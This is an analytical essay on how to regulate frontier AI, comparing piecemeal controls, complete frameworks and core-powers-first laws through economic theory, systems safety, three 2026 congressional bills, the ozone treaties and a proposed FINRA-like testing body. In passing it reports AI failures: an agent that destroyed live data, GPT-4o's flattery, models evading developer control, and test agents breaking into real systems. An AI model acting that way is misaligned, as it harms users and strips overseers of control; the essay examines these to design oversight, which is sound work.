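The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster gave a more general reason to distrust partial reform in "The General Theory of Second Best" (1956). An economy might reach its best state only if several conditions all hold, such as every product selling for what it costs to make one more unit. Lipsey and Lancaster proved that if one of these conditions cannot be met, the best achievable state generally violates the others too.

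Suppose a monopoly sells a town's electricity at 20 percent above cost, the government can't change that, and gas sells at cost plus a 20 percent tax. The tax keeps the relative price of the two fuels right. Abolishing it would correct the price of gas but leave the town worse off, because households would burn gas in cases where electricity would have used fewer resources. So counting how many conditions for efficiency are met doesn't show which of two situations is better. Lipsey and Lancaster used this conclusion to criticize what they called "piecemeal welfare economics."

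A control on one AI activity can push people into another that nobody controls. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that regulation often displaces harm in this way. Companies can move a function to another department or country, pass the risk on to their customers, or split a system into pieces that each fall below a legal threshold. The regulated activity then looks safer, but the harm occurs where there is less oversight.

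A law that requires tests before public release, and ignores what a developer does with its models internally, might have this effect. The developer could keep an untested model inside the company and put it to work on software or research. Let p be the harm from an hour of untested public use and q the harm from an hour of untested internal use. Testing prevents a share e of the public harm. There were E hours of public use before the law, and m of them move inside the company to avoid the tests. Then

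change in total harm = m(q − (1 − e)p) − epE

The last term, epE, is the harm that tests would prevent if no hours of use moved from public to internal. The rest is the harm that moving adds. Suppose, for illustration, that E = 100, p = 1 and e = 0.5, so the tests would prevent 50 units of harm if nothing moved. If internal use is three times as dangerous as untested public use (q = 3), each hour that moves adds 2.5 units, and the law does more harm than good once more than 20 of the 100 hours move. If internal use is only as dangerous as untested public use (q = 1), the law can't make things worse even if every hour moves. The law can backfire only if an hour of untested internal use is more dangerous than an hour of untested public use.

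Whether internal use is safer than public release depends on the kind of harm. For crimes committed with a chatbot's help, internal use is probably much safer, since a few thousand employees include fewer criminals than the general public. For a model that acts against its developer's wishes, internal use could easily be worse, because models used internally tend to be newer and may have access to the company's own code and training systems. The letter from ARI raised this second concern. It said that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, and asked for examinations before internal as well as public deployment.

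One reply is that if a control leaves a known gap, another control can close it. The theorem shows that a partial reform can do harm, but gives no reason to think that it usually does. Economists later looked for safe partial reforms. In "A Theory of Piecemeal Policy Recommendations" (1977) and related work, Tatsuo Hatta showed that a country can gain by lowering its highest tariff first, if the product is a substitute for the others. The equivalent for AI would be to start with the most dangerous use that no control covers, which for loss of control might well be internal use.

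The theorem of the second best also applies to frameworks. No national law covers foreign developers, so even the most complete American framework would reform only part of the world's AI industry. A framework can also remove controls that were working. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the Great American AI Act to be the best federal framework for frontier AI safety proposed up to then, but thought the bill would do net harm as written because its sweeping pre-emption would override state AI laws. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that a draft Anthropic had circulated in Congress might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it already was.

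### Accidents in which every part works

In December 1999, NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander as it descended to the surface of Mars. The most likely explanation is that its legs shook slightly as they unfolded, as engineers knew they would, and the software treated the resulting signal as a touchdown and turned off the engines while the craft was still well above the ground. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, uses the case in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) because no part had broken. The legs behaved normally and the software did what its specification required, but the designers had failed to consider how the two would interact.

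Leveson calls this a component interaction accident, and argues that safety belongs to a whole system rather than to its parts. Making every part more reliable would not have saved the lander. Her method therefore starts at the top. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, which shows who gives orders to whom and what information comes back, from the machine up through its operators and managers to the regulator and the legislature. For each order, they ask how it could be unsafe:

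- nobody gives it when it is needed
- someone gives it when it does harm
- it comes too early, too late or in the wrong sequence
- it stops too soon or goes on too long

An order to suspend an AI model could go wrong in four ways. The regulator might never issue it, might issue it while hospitals depend on the model, might issue it after thieves have copied the weights, or might lift it before the developer has finished the repair. The regulator can avoid cutting off hospitals only if it knows who is using the model. That information has to come from a different control, which whoever drafted the suspension power may not have considered.

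The accidents earlier in this account fit Leveson's description quite well. In the reconstructed Replit accident, the test program, the database and the agent each did an ordinary job, and together they destroyed live data. The changes that made GPT-4o a flatterer may have combined in a similar way. Controls can interact badly with each other as well. A privacy rule that makes a company delete its logs early can defeat an incident rule that makes it investigate any serious harm it learns about, even if the company obeys both perfectly. (It also follows that nobody can work out the protection from several controls just by multiplying their separate success rates.)

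Paz starts from much the same premise as Leveson, that harm often comes from interactions between things that are harmless in isolation, but he recommends something close to the controls-first view. He would have regulators treat each policy as an experiment on a system that reacts to it, simulate the likely reactions, watch what happens, and revise. His main target is laws that sort AI systems into risk categories in advance, as the EU's does. Developers learn to design around the categories, and a system that is harmless alone may become dangerous once a customer builds it into a larger process. If interactions are hard to foresee, people drafting a complete framework will miss many of them too.

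Leveson's method is also hard to apply to AI in practice. It developed in fields like aerospace, where one organization can usually specify the whole system and order changes to any part of it. In AI, nobody can do that. A developer trains the model, another company builds an agent with it, and a customer connects the agent to a database that neither of them has seen. A legislature could require each of them to analyze its own part, or make one of them responsible for the combination. Leveson's argument strongly supports the second option, and repeating the analysis whenever someone adds a control, but it gives much less reason to delay a logging rule until the rest of the system is ready.

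### Regulatory debt

The most recent of the four arguments compares improvised regulation to technical debt, the programmers' term for the result of taking shortcuts to ship a product on time. Ward Cunningham, who coined the term in 1992, thought some debt was reasonable, since a working product today may be worth messier code tomorrow. But each new feature is harder to build on a bad foundation, and eventually the team has to stop and rebuild. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) say that American technology policy has the same problem. They use "regulatory debt" to mean the result of governing new technologies with laws that legislators wrote for other purposes and industries.

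Ramzanali and Lenhart's clearest example is from June 2026. The Commerce Department used export controls, which exist to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign buyers, to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next one. Within weeks, the government lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call such methods "presidential regulation" and find them less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary agency rules. Outsiders had no settled test for judging whether the models were too dangerous in June, or whether they had become safe enough when the restrictions ended.

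AI companies depend on older technology markets that Congress never properly regulated. They train their models on data from websites, social media and data brokers, run them on rented cloud computers, and reach users through search engines, browsers and app stores. Ramzanali and Lenhart blame this lack of regulation for concentrated markets, secretive companies and widespread surveillance. They say a law about a handful of frontier developers may be necessary but would not address these problems. They give some credit to state laws in California and New York, which require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and in Illinois, which will soon make frontier developers hire independent auditors.

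They want Congress to create an expert agency to enforce rules on safety testing and transparency, promote competition, protect data from surveillance and theft, and prepare for whatever technology comes next. They don't think an industry self-regulator could replace it, because the one in American finance works only under a federal agency and a large body of federal law.

The comparison with technical debt in software supports the case for a complete framework less than it seems to. Cunningham's team knowingly took shortcuts, shipped the product, learned from a working version, and then rebuilt it, which is close to what the controls-first view recommends. The comparison does support a commitment to rebuild before the shortcuts cause unmanageable problems, but governments are much worse than programmers at rebuilding in time.

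The definition of debt is also narrower than the conclusion drawn from it. Stretching export-control law to cover a chatbot is a good example of debt, but California's reporting law is not, because legislators wrote it for frontier AI, though it may be incomplete. The export-control episode is therefore strong evidence against improvising with existing powers, and weaker evidence against adding well-designed controls one at a time. The improvised power was also one of the few the government had during those few weeks, and if officials had waited for the right statute, they would have had to rely on persuasion.

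### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals for a federal framework, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them for Transformer, an AI policy newsletter that openly favors strong legislation. Representatives Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on December 2, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day, according to Targeted News Service. The third proposal is Representative Lori Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act, a bill from July.

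| | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Two Democrats and a Republican | A Democrat | A Democrat |
| Regulator | New, in the Commerce Department | New, in the Commerce Department | New, in the Commerce Department |
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations |
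| What a model needs | To meet safety standards set by the government | Approval before release | No binding federal safety standards |
| Power to block | Yes, held by the Commerce Secretary, with emergency orders to halt | Yes, by refusing approval | Yes, for dangerous models |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three. It is also the only one that clearly deals with the second-best problem, since evaluators would test models before internal as well as public deployment. MONITOR would, in effect, require a license before a company could release a model, but if the license is needed only for release, a developer could still use an unapproved model internally. Schiff seems to have had this danger in mind. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*,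 praised the idea of independent monitors working inside AI companies and wanted the law to make every company accept them. A monitor would at least see internal use, even without the power to forbid it.

SAFE goes further than the others in two more ways. Its sponsors would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so a victim of a runaway agent could sue even if the regulator had missed the danger. The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and require a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

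All of this depends on having people who can do the work. In June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed an earlier blueprint for regulating frontier AI. It argued that a requirement to pass a test before release is only as strong as the agency's capacity to keep up with releases, which applies equally to these bills. If CAISI is short of staff, it must either approve models without proper testing or delay safe ones. The blueprint relied on private assessors, which would mean building a new industry from scratch. The review suggested that government testing could be both faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers. This favors SAFE over the other two bills, at least while the number of developers stays small. The review also argued that the other duties would get their real consequences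 from liability for severe harms, which was the hardest part to turn into a workable standard.

Supporters of private testing disagree. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verifiers, welcomed the FRONTIER Act in a statement published by Capitol Releases. He argued that "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work" because the technology is hard to measure and moves faster than any law. He would rather have verifiers compete and answer for real-world results. He has an obvious stake in that outcome, but his objection applies to any framework whose requirements Congress would have to amend. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs presents SAFE as built to adapt as the technology changes, and the draft does let the government set the safety standards later. That flexibility also makes the framework less complete on the day it passes.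 Most of its measures would not apply for 18 months.

The treatment of state law has changed a good deal in a few months. The July version of FRONTIER would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a bill that would have imposed a duty to design against catastrophic risks, created a power to block releases, and overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The three December bills would leave stronger state laws in place, and Jacobs calls SAFE "a floor – not a ceiling."

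This lowers the risk that worried Bullock, since a weak federal rule would no longer override a stronger state one. But it also gives up part of what a complete framework was for. If any state can add requirements to the federal ones, developers will face piecemeal controls on top of the national framework, and somebody will have to work out how the two interact.

A single law meant to cover everything can also leave gaps. The July text, Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists a model's evasion of its developer's or user's control among the catastrophic risks. It excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm that a model does in combination with other software if the model "did not materially contribute" to it. The second exclusion is reasonable as a rule about blame, because a developer should not have to answer for every program running alongside its model.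 But in the kind of accident Leveson describes, each company can argue that its own part worked as specified and that the material contribution came from somewhere else.

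## The case for settling powers and duties first and the technical rules later

A legislature can decide who may stop a release, who must hand over records and who pays the inspectors even though nobody yet knows how to write a reliable test for whether an AI model is deceiving its developer. Supporters of the core-rules-first view would therefore have the legislature set powers, duties and a procedure for revision now, and let a regulator add technical requirements as the science improves. They agree with the controls-first camp that a full set of requirements would be guesswork now, and with the framework-first camp that somebody has to be in charge from the beginning.

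### Etzioni's two cameras

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni proposed something similar for policy in general in "Mixed-Scanning: A 'Third' Approach to Decision-Making" (1967), three years after Dror's reply to Lindblom. He compared policymaking to watching the weather by satellite. A planner who wanted complete information would photograph the whole sky in detail and get more pictures than anyone could analyze. An incrementalist would watch the places where storms had formed recently, and a few places nearby, and miss a hurricane anywhere else. Etzioni would use one wide-angle camera to cover the whole sky roughly and a second camera to zoom in on whatever looked suspicious. He admitted that this would miss trouble visible only in detail.

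Policymakers can make a few fundamental decisions after a rough look at the main alternatives, and then make many small decisions within the limits those set. Etzioni argued that incrementalists overlook how much the small decisions depend on the fundamental ones. US military spending rose from about 5 percent of national output in 1950 to about 10 percent in 1951, because of the Korean War, and stayed near that level for the rest of the decade. Someone who studied only the later budgets would see small adjustments and might conclude that Lindblom was right about incrementalism, but the decision to go to war had set the spending level from which those adjustments were made.

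Every InjecAgent test involves an attacker, so the tests examine only one part of what agents do, though in detail. A regulator following Etzioni would also assign someone to look regularly, if roughly, at everything agents do. But people cannot always tell beforehand which decisions are fundamental. For example, the amount of computing power above which a law applies determines which companies the law covers, even though it looks like a technical detail.

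### Common goals and local methods

Etzioni said little about how small decisions should feed back into the fundamental ones. Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin, who study law and public policy, described a way to do it in "Learning from Difference" (2008), an article about the European Union. They call it experimentalist governance, and it runs in a cycle:

1. Central and local bodies together set broad goals and ways to measure progress.
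2. Local bodies, which may be governments or companies, choose their own methods.
3. In return for this freedom, they report their results and let others compare them with the results of different methods.
4. Everyone revises the goals, the measures and the procedures in the light of the comparison, and the cycle starts again.

The EU's water law of 2000 took roughly this approach. It set the goal of "good" water, let each country plan for its own rivers, and had scientists from different countries compare their measurements until "good" meant about the same everywhere. But in 2018 the European Environment Agency found that only about 40 percent of surface waters had reached good ecological condition.

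Sabel and Zeitlin think the method suits cases where nobody knows the best solution and nobody is strong enough to impose one. It often also needs what lawyers call a penalty default, an outcome so unattractive that the parties would rather cooperate than let it happen. AI companies already choose their own methods and publish safety frameworks, but they mostly lack a common measure of results and a penalty for refusing to revise.

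In February 2026, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger of Oxford and Urs Gasser of the Technical University of Munich applied a similar idea to AI in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*. The European Commission had announced that it would revise the AI Act before the whole act was in force, and the two professors thought both supporters and opponents were far too sure of themselves. They recall that in the early days of steam trains, the authorities worried that passengers would suffocate above 20 miles an hour and neglected the exploding boilers. AI regulators could easily make the same kind of mistake.

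But they also reject waiting, which they compare to letting pollution run its course before cleaning it up. In their view, governments would have to choose between acting wrongly and waiting only if they got a single attempt. They want regulators to collect evidence and adjust the rules throughout a law's life, and to keep improving how they learn. They concede that this is hard because laws are difficult to agree on and institutions tend to prefer stability.

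Another difficulty is that a government can revise a law without having learned anything. In this example, the Commission was apparently responding to pressure from the Trump administration. A revision procedure therefore needs some way to make the people revising the rules look at evidence.

### The ozone treaties

The treaties that protect the ozone layer did unusually well at settling powers and duties first and the technical rules later. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. When governments met in Vienna in March 1985, they failed to agree on limits. The United States and the European Community each wanted other countries to adopt the limits it already had. The United States had banned most CFC sprays, and the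 Community had capped its capacity to produce CFCs.

The Vienna Convention obliged countries to cooperate on research, share data and hold regular meetings, which could adopt further treaties called protocols. It did not require them to cut CFCs, but negotiators agreed to aim for a protocol on CFCs by 1987. Two months after the convention, British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and governments already had a process for responding.

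The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 froze consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels from mid-1989 and scheduled cuts of 20 percent from 1993 and 50 percent from 1998. Scientists had not yet settled whether CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole. In London in 1990 the parties replaced the 50 percent cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for developed countries to 1996. Later amendments added more chemicals. In a 2022 assessment, scientists expected ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

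The protocol made its limits fairly easy to tighten. The parties had to review them at least every four years, using reports from expert panels. They could adjust the limits for chemicals already on the list by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds vote of countries that together accounted for at least half of consumption. The adjustment bound every party about six months later, including those that had voted against it. Only new chemicals required an amendment that each country had to ratify.

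The limits applied to a weighted total:

calculated consumption = Σ (production + imports − exports) × ozone-depleting potential

CFC-11 has an ozone-depletion potential of 1 and CFC-113 has one of 0.8, so a country that replaced 100 tonnes of CFC-11 with 100 tonnes of CFC-113 lowered its weighted total by 20. The treaty fixed the total and let governments and companies choose how to meet it, much as Sabel and Zeitlin recommend. It also restricted CFC trade between members and countries that refused to join, which served as the penalty default.

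AI has some of these advantages and lacks others:

| What helped with ozone | The position with AI |
|---|---|
| A quantity that everyone could measure in tonnes | No agreed measure of how dangerous a model is |
| Air samples that could expose cheating | Little outside evidence of what companies do with models internally |
| A few large producers, with DuPont making about a quarter of the supply | A few frontier developers, but anyone can copy a model once its weights are public |
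| Substitutes that the same companies could sell | No safer product that does everything the risky one does |
| A trade penalty for staying out | Possible through access to markets and chips, though a military model needs no foreign customers |
| Damage that built up over decades | Some harms that could happen suddenly |

The lack of a reliable measure is probably the most serious problem. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, observe that there is no settled science of assessing frontier models. Models reach the top score on old tests, and a result may no longer apply once the developer changes the system. Ozone regulators had better evidence, even when a producer was hiding emissions. In 2018 scientists found from air samples that CFC-11 emissions were rising again. They later traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions fell.

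Climate change is a reason not to generalize from the ozone success. Like the Vienna convention, the 1992 UN climate convention set general duties first and left numerical limits to a later protocol, yet global emissions are much higher today. Even the ozone negotiators took more than four years to get from Vienna to the first binding limit, whereas the weapons risk behind Anthropic's stronger safeguards became a real concern in eight months.

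### A FINRA for AI

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a new American body to test frontier models. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that writes and enforces rules for US stockbrokers. Brokers pay for it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it.

Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, argues that AI is advancing faster than anyone's understanding of it, so the tests have to change quickly. The new body he proposes would choose the benchmarks that make a model "frontier-class" and might update its evaluations every quarter. It would first develop them with the companies, then write its own secret tests so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before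 release. Once the tests had proved effective, models would have to pass them to be sold in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough.

According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis wanted the watchdog running by the end of the year, with a majority-independent board. The heads of Microsoft and OpenAI praised the idea, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly helped develop a version that would answer to the SEC. The administration circulated a draft executive order, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that the order had run into delays.

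Critics such as Ramzanali and Lenhart answer that FINRA works only because of the law and the agency above it. Steele (2026), a former Treasury official, accepts in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* that self-regulation could be one piece of AI regulation, but never all of it.

They are right about the order of events. Congress passed the Securities Exchange Act in 1934, and a 1938 law led to the brokers' association that later became FINRA. Hassabis would start with the association and its tests, and add the legal power afterwards. His proposal is therefore closer to the controls-first view than it looks. It settles who does the testing and how the tests change, but not who decides that the tests have proved effective, or when. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio made this objection at the time. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that Bengio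 understood the practical case for a voluntary start but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system.

The early history of securities regulation is a better example of settling powers first. The SEC initially left most regulation to the stock exchanges. William O. Douglas, an early chairman, wanted the government to "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door." According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, experience exposed gaps in self-regulation, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power to review the exchanges' rules, change them and write its own. The basic law survived and grew stronger, but the major revision came 41 years after it was passed.

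FINRA's record is also poor in places, even with the SEC's backing. Kahn reports that FINRA labeled no brokerages "restricted" in the first year after it gained the power to apply that label to high-risk firms. A consulting firm that works with securities lawyers counted at least 13 that deserved it.

The US Constitution also limits how much can be left for later. Congress generally can't give a private body coercive power unless public officials keep the final say. A federal appeals court recently concluded that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage through a fast procedure before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI body that could keep a developer's model off the market would have similar power. If it begins without a law authorizing it, it can test models and publish the results, but it will have trouble blocking a model if the developer objects.

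### What belongs in the core

An item belongs in the core if people can settle it with current knowledge and if it will be harder to settle later. Inspectors' access to models meets both conditions. Nobody needs a theory of deception to decide that inspectors may examine a model, and a company that has spent years choosing what to show them will resist giving up that choice. The pass mark on a test for biological weapons can't be settled with current knowledge, so the law should specify only who sets it.

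Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, works through most of these choices. Together with the proposals from Nguyen and colleagues and the Cato Institute, they suggest roughly this division:

| Question | Fix in the law | Leave open to revision |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | The supervising agency sets the threshold | The threshold itself, initially 10²⁶ operations of training computation |
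| What can inspectors see? | Models and records, including models for internal use | The tests they run |
| Who can block a model? | A public agency, with deadlines and appeals to a court | The results that count as failing |
| Who pays? | A compulsory levy with upper and lower limits | The amount each year |
| Who runs the body? | A board with an independent majority | The number of industry seats |
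| How do rules change? | The agency can demand a new rule by a deadline, and write one if the answer is inadequate | The rules |

Thomas and Nguyen and colleagues disagree about money and structure. Thomas would put a levy on companies that provide computing power, so that no single developer could threaten to stop paying. Nguyen and colleagues don't want industry money to fund the work of defining "safe," because banks paid the agencies that rated their bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. They would let industry pay for shared testing tools, but would tie the money to guaranteed access so that companies couldn't quietly withdraw the money or the access. They would also settle in advance how to handle classified findings, since secrecy tends to expand when nobody has set its limits.

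The last row of the table does the work of a penalty default. Suppose a stricter rule would cost the industry c. If the industry body stalls, there is a probability π that the agency imposes its own rule, at a cost of D. Ignoring any gain from delay, the industry does better to agree when

c < πD

If D is $100 million and π is 0.5, the industry should accept any rule that costs less than $50 million. If the agency is so short of staff that π falls to 0.05, that limit drops to $5 million. With no agency, stalling is always cheaper than accepting a rule. During Hassabis's voluntary phase, the main pressures on companies would be concern for their reputation and fear of a future law.

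Thomas wants the board to protect the system from politics as well as from industry. The Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* lets the president remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so Thomas would give board members terms of more than four years and let only the board dismiss them. This protection is limited because the scheme is constitutional only if the agency above the board can overrule it.

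### Whether a thin core leaves the same gaps

A short law can contain a systematic gap as easily as a long one. Hassabis would review models before release, which leaves out models used only inside the company that developed them, and he would exempt every model below the frontier. Thomas's version covers internal use. The Cato Institute would replace the single body with several small ones, each under an existing agency, such as one for cybersecurity and one for biology. But no existing agency regulates whether a model escapes its developer's control, so that risk could easily be left unassigned. A revision procedure would fix this only if someone had a duty to look for risks that no existing body covers, which is the role of the wide-angle camera in Etzioni's analogy.

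ARI and its allies, on the framework-first side, object to leaving the standards unsettled. They told the Senate that any federal law must at least include government-set safety standards, independent audits and protection for stronger state laws. A core-rules-first law can meet most of these demands if it requires, rather than merely allows, the government to issue standards. The SAFE AI Act draft comes close, since it creates the powers now and lets the government write standards later. On that reading, the two camps differ mainly over how much a law must contain when it passes.

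Supporters of adding controls one at a time worry that a new agency will get its powers before it knows how to use them. Karnofsky would rather begin with expert institutes that start with few powers and earn more of them. The export-control episode of June 2026 partly supports him, since the government had the power to stop Anthropic's models but no standard for using it. A law should therefore require the agency to give reasons and meet deadlines even before it has good tests. Thomas also thinks some of the work can start before Congress acts, with developers drafting test guidelines under a voluntary agreement and the government buying only from companies that follow them.

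Irreversible harms are the hardest case for both of these views. In an earlier article for Lawfare, Thomas argued that such harms require action beforehand, including tests before release and a way to halt a system. If a law creates an agency that writes its first binding test two years later, the law protects nobody from these harms in the meantime.

A law that leaves technical rules for later can also say what happens if they are late. In 1984 the US Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to set treatment standards for hazardous waste. If the agency missed the final deadline in May 1990, companies would be banned from burying the remaining untreated wastes. The agency issued the last group of standards that month. An AI law could likewise say that if the regulator has no test for a listed danger by a certain date, developers may not release or internally deploy models above a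 certain size. The rule would be crude and would punish careful companies for a slow regulator, but those companies would then want the regulator to have enough staff to finish the tests on time.

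## Whether separate controls add up to protection

Suppose, for illustration, that a company runs three controls and each misses 10 percent of failures. If the misses are independent, a failure gets past all three only 0.1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). On this arithmetic, the controls-first view looks right, because even a mediocre control cuts the remaining failures by a factor of ten.

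Now suppose that 5 percent of failures defeat all three controls at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, one tsunami disabled all but one of the working emergency diesel generators, which were meant to back each other up. In this case, the company's controls miss about 5 percent of failures. If there is no common cause but a fifth of the company's deployments lie outside all three controls, the controls miss about 20 percent.

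A company may have both problems. Let u be the share of failures that occur in uncovered deployments, c the share of the rest that defeat every control at once, m the rate at which each control misses the others, and n the number of controls. Then

share missed = u + (1 − u)[c + (1 − c)mⁿ]

With u = 0.2, c = 0.05, m = 0.1 and n = 3, the company misses 24.1 percent of failures. It could try to improve in several ways:

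| Change | Share of failures missed |
|---|---|
| None | 24.1% |
| Add a fourth control as good as the others | 24.0% |
| Halve every control's miss rate | 24.0% |
| Halve the common-cause share | 22.1% |
| Halve the uncovered share | 14.6% |

This company would waste almost all the money it spent on better controls of the kind it already has. Shared causes and missing coverage can matter more than the quality of any one control. But if u and c were both only 0.1 percent, a fourth control would cut the missed failures by about 30 percent, so the case for adding controls depends on how large u and c are.

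Testing each control separately won't reveal what share of failures would get past all of them. Three controls that each miss 10 percent of failures could together miss anything from zero to 10 percent, depending on how many of the same failures they miss. To find out, someone has to put the same failures through all three and count how many none of them catches.

### What existing rules and policies leave out

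Nobody has a good estimate of u for AI. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) addresses the question indirectly, using 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. The sample leaves out scams, misinformation and deliberate misuse. A program searched the incident reports for signs of compliance with nine provisions from the EU AI Act, the EU's data protection law (GDPR), and a voluntary framework from the US standards agency NIST. For example, it counted words like "recall" or "shutdown" as evidence that someone had withdrawn the system.

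The program flagged 47 incidents, or 9.8 percent, as non-compliant under two or more of the three frameworks. For each pair of frameworks, the incidents flagged under both made up 2.2 to 11.3 percent of those flagged under either. Mumtaz and colleagues conclude that the frameworks cover partly different things, but that having several does not automatically provide a safety net.

The overlap figures are weak evidence for either conclusion. The program flagged about 370 incidents under the AI Act and only nine under the GDPR, so the overlap for that pair would be just 2.4 percent even if all nine were flagged under both laws. Since no pair had an overlap below 2.2 percent, at least eight of the nine were flagged under both. That is little evidence of a common cause, because the program flagged 77 percent of all the incidents under the AI Act, and about seven of the nine would therefore be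 expected to overlap by chance.

In the study, "non-compliant" means that the public reports contained no evidence of compliance. The study therefore measures how often outsiders can see a control working, which may differ a lot from how often it works. In 57.5 percent of incidents, the reports contained signs that someone had withdrawn or suspended the system, but only 9.4 percent had signs of continuous monitoring. The sample also starts four years before the EU adopted the AI Act.

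Companies' own monitoring detected 24 of the 480 incidents. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits revealed the rest. The true share detected by companies is probably higher, because problems that they find and fix quietly won't appear in a public database. Of the incidents that companies detected themselves, 87.5 percent showed full or partial compliance with the AI Act's monitoring rule, against 5.3 percent of the others. But the program used the method of detection to score compliance with that rule, which accounts for part of the difference.

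The scores in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* are a more direct test of whether controls add up. The AI safety organization SaferAI scored 12 company safety frameworks on 65 criteria, drawn from the practices of industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best framework scored 34 percent and the median was 18. SaferAI also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice of any of the 12 on every criterion:

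| Area | Median | All the best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

A company that adopted every good control in the industry would still lack nearly half of what the criteria require. Most of the industry left out the same things. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for risks that nobody has identified yet, and none reached 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. To address the danger that a model escapes its developer's control, companies typically described research they hoped to do rather than safeguards. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

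SaferAI scored companies' documents, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The criteria also build on an earlier proposal from some of the same people, so a low score may partly reflect a company's disagreement with them. The differences between areas are still informative. Companies could earn most of the available points on decisions and checks by copying one another, but none has much for the others to copy on risk analysis. This pattern fits the core-rules-first view.

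### Five recurrent gaps

The gap that critics raise most often is internal use, which rules about public release don't cover. In July 2026, only Anthropic's own staff used its most capable model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) is more likely to come from use within the company than from outside use. If, for example, rules missed a fifth of deployments and failures were three times as common there, those deployments would account for 43 percent of all failures. California's SB 53 narrows this gap by requiring the largest developers to publish a framework that covers how they manage the risks of internal use. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million, though it is unclear what would count as breaking it.

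The EU's AI Act may leave a gap around test environments, because it exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers think this exempts companies' tests even when the agent under test breaks into a real company's systems, as happened several times in 2026. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but the act uses that phrase for trials that someone deliberately runs outside a laboratory or simulation, so a simulation that accidentally connects to the internet may not count. However, the act separately requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, and a regulator could argue that this includes the risks of testing.

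When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model without the developer's logs or monitoring, and can train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The developer can still evaluate the model before publishing it, but if an incident later reveals a serious fault, nobody can recall the copies.

Thresholds leave out smaller developers on purpose, which spares them a lot of paperwork. SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. But good prompts and tools can improve a model as much as training it with up to twenty times more computation, so a model trained with a tenth of the threshold could perform like one well above it.

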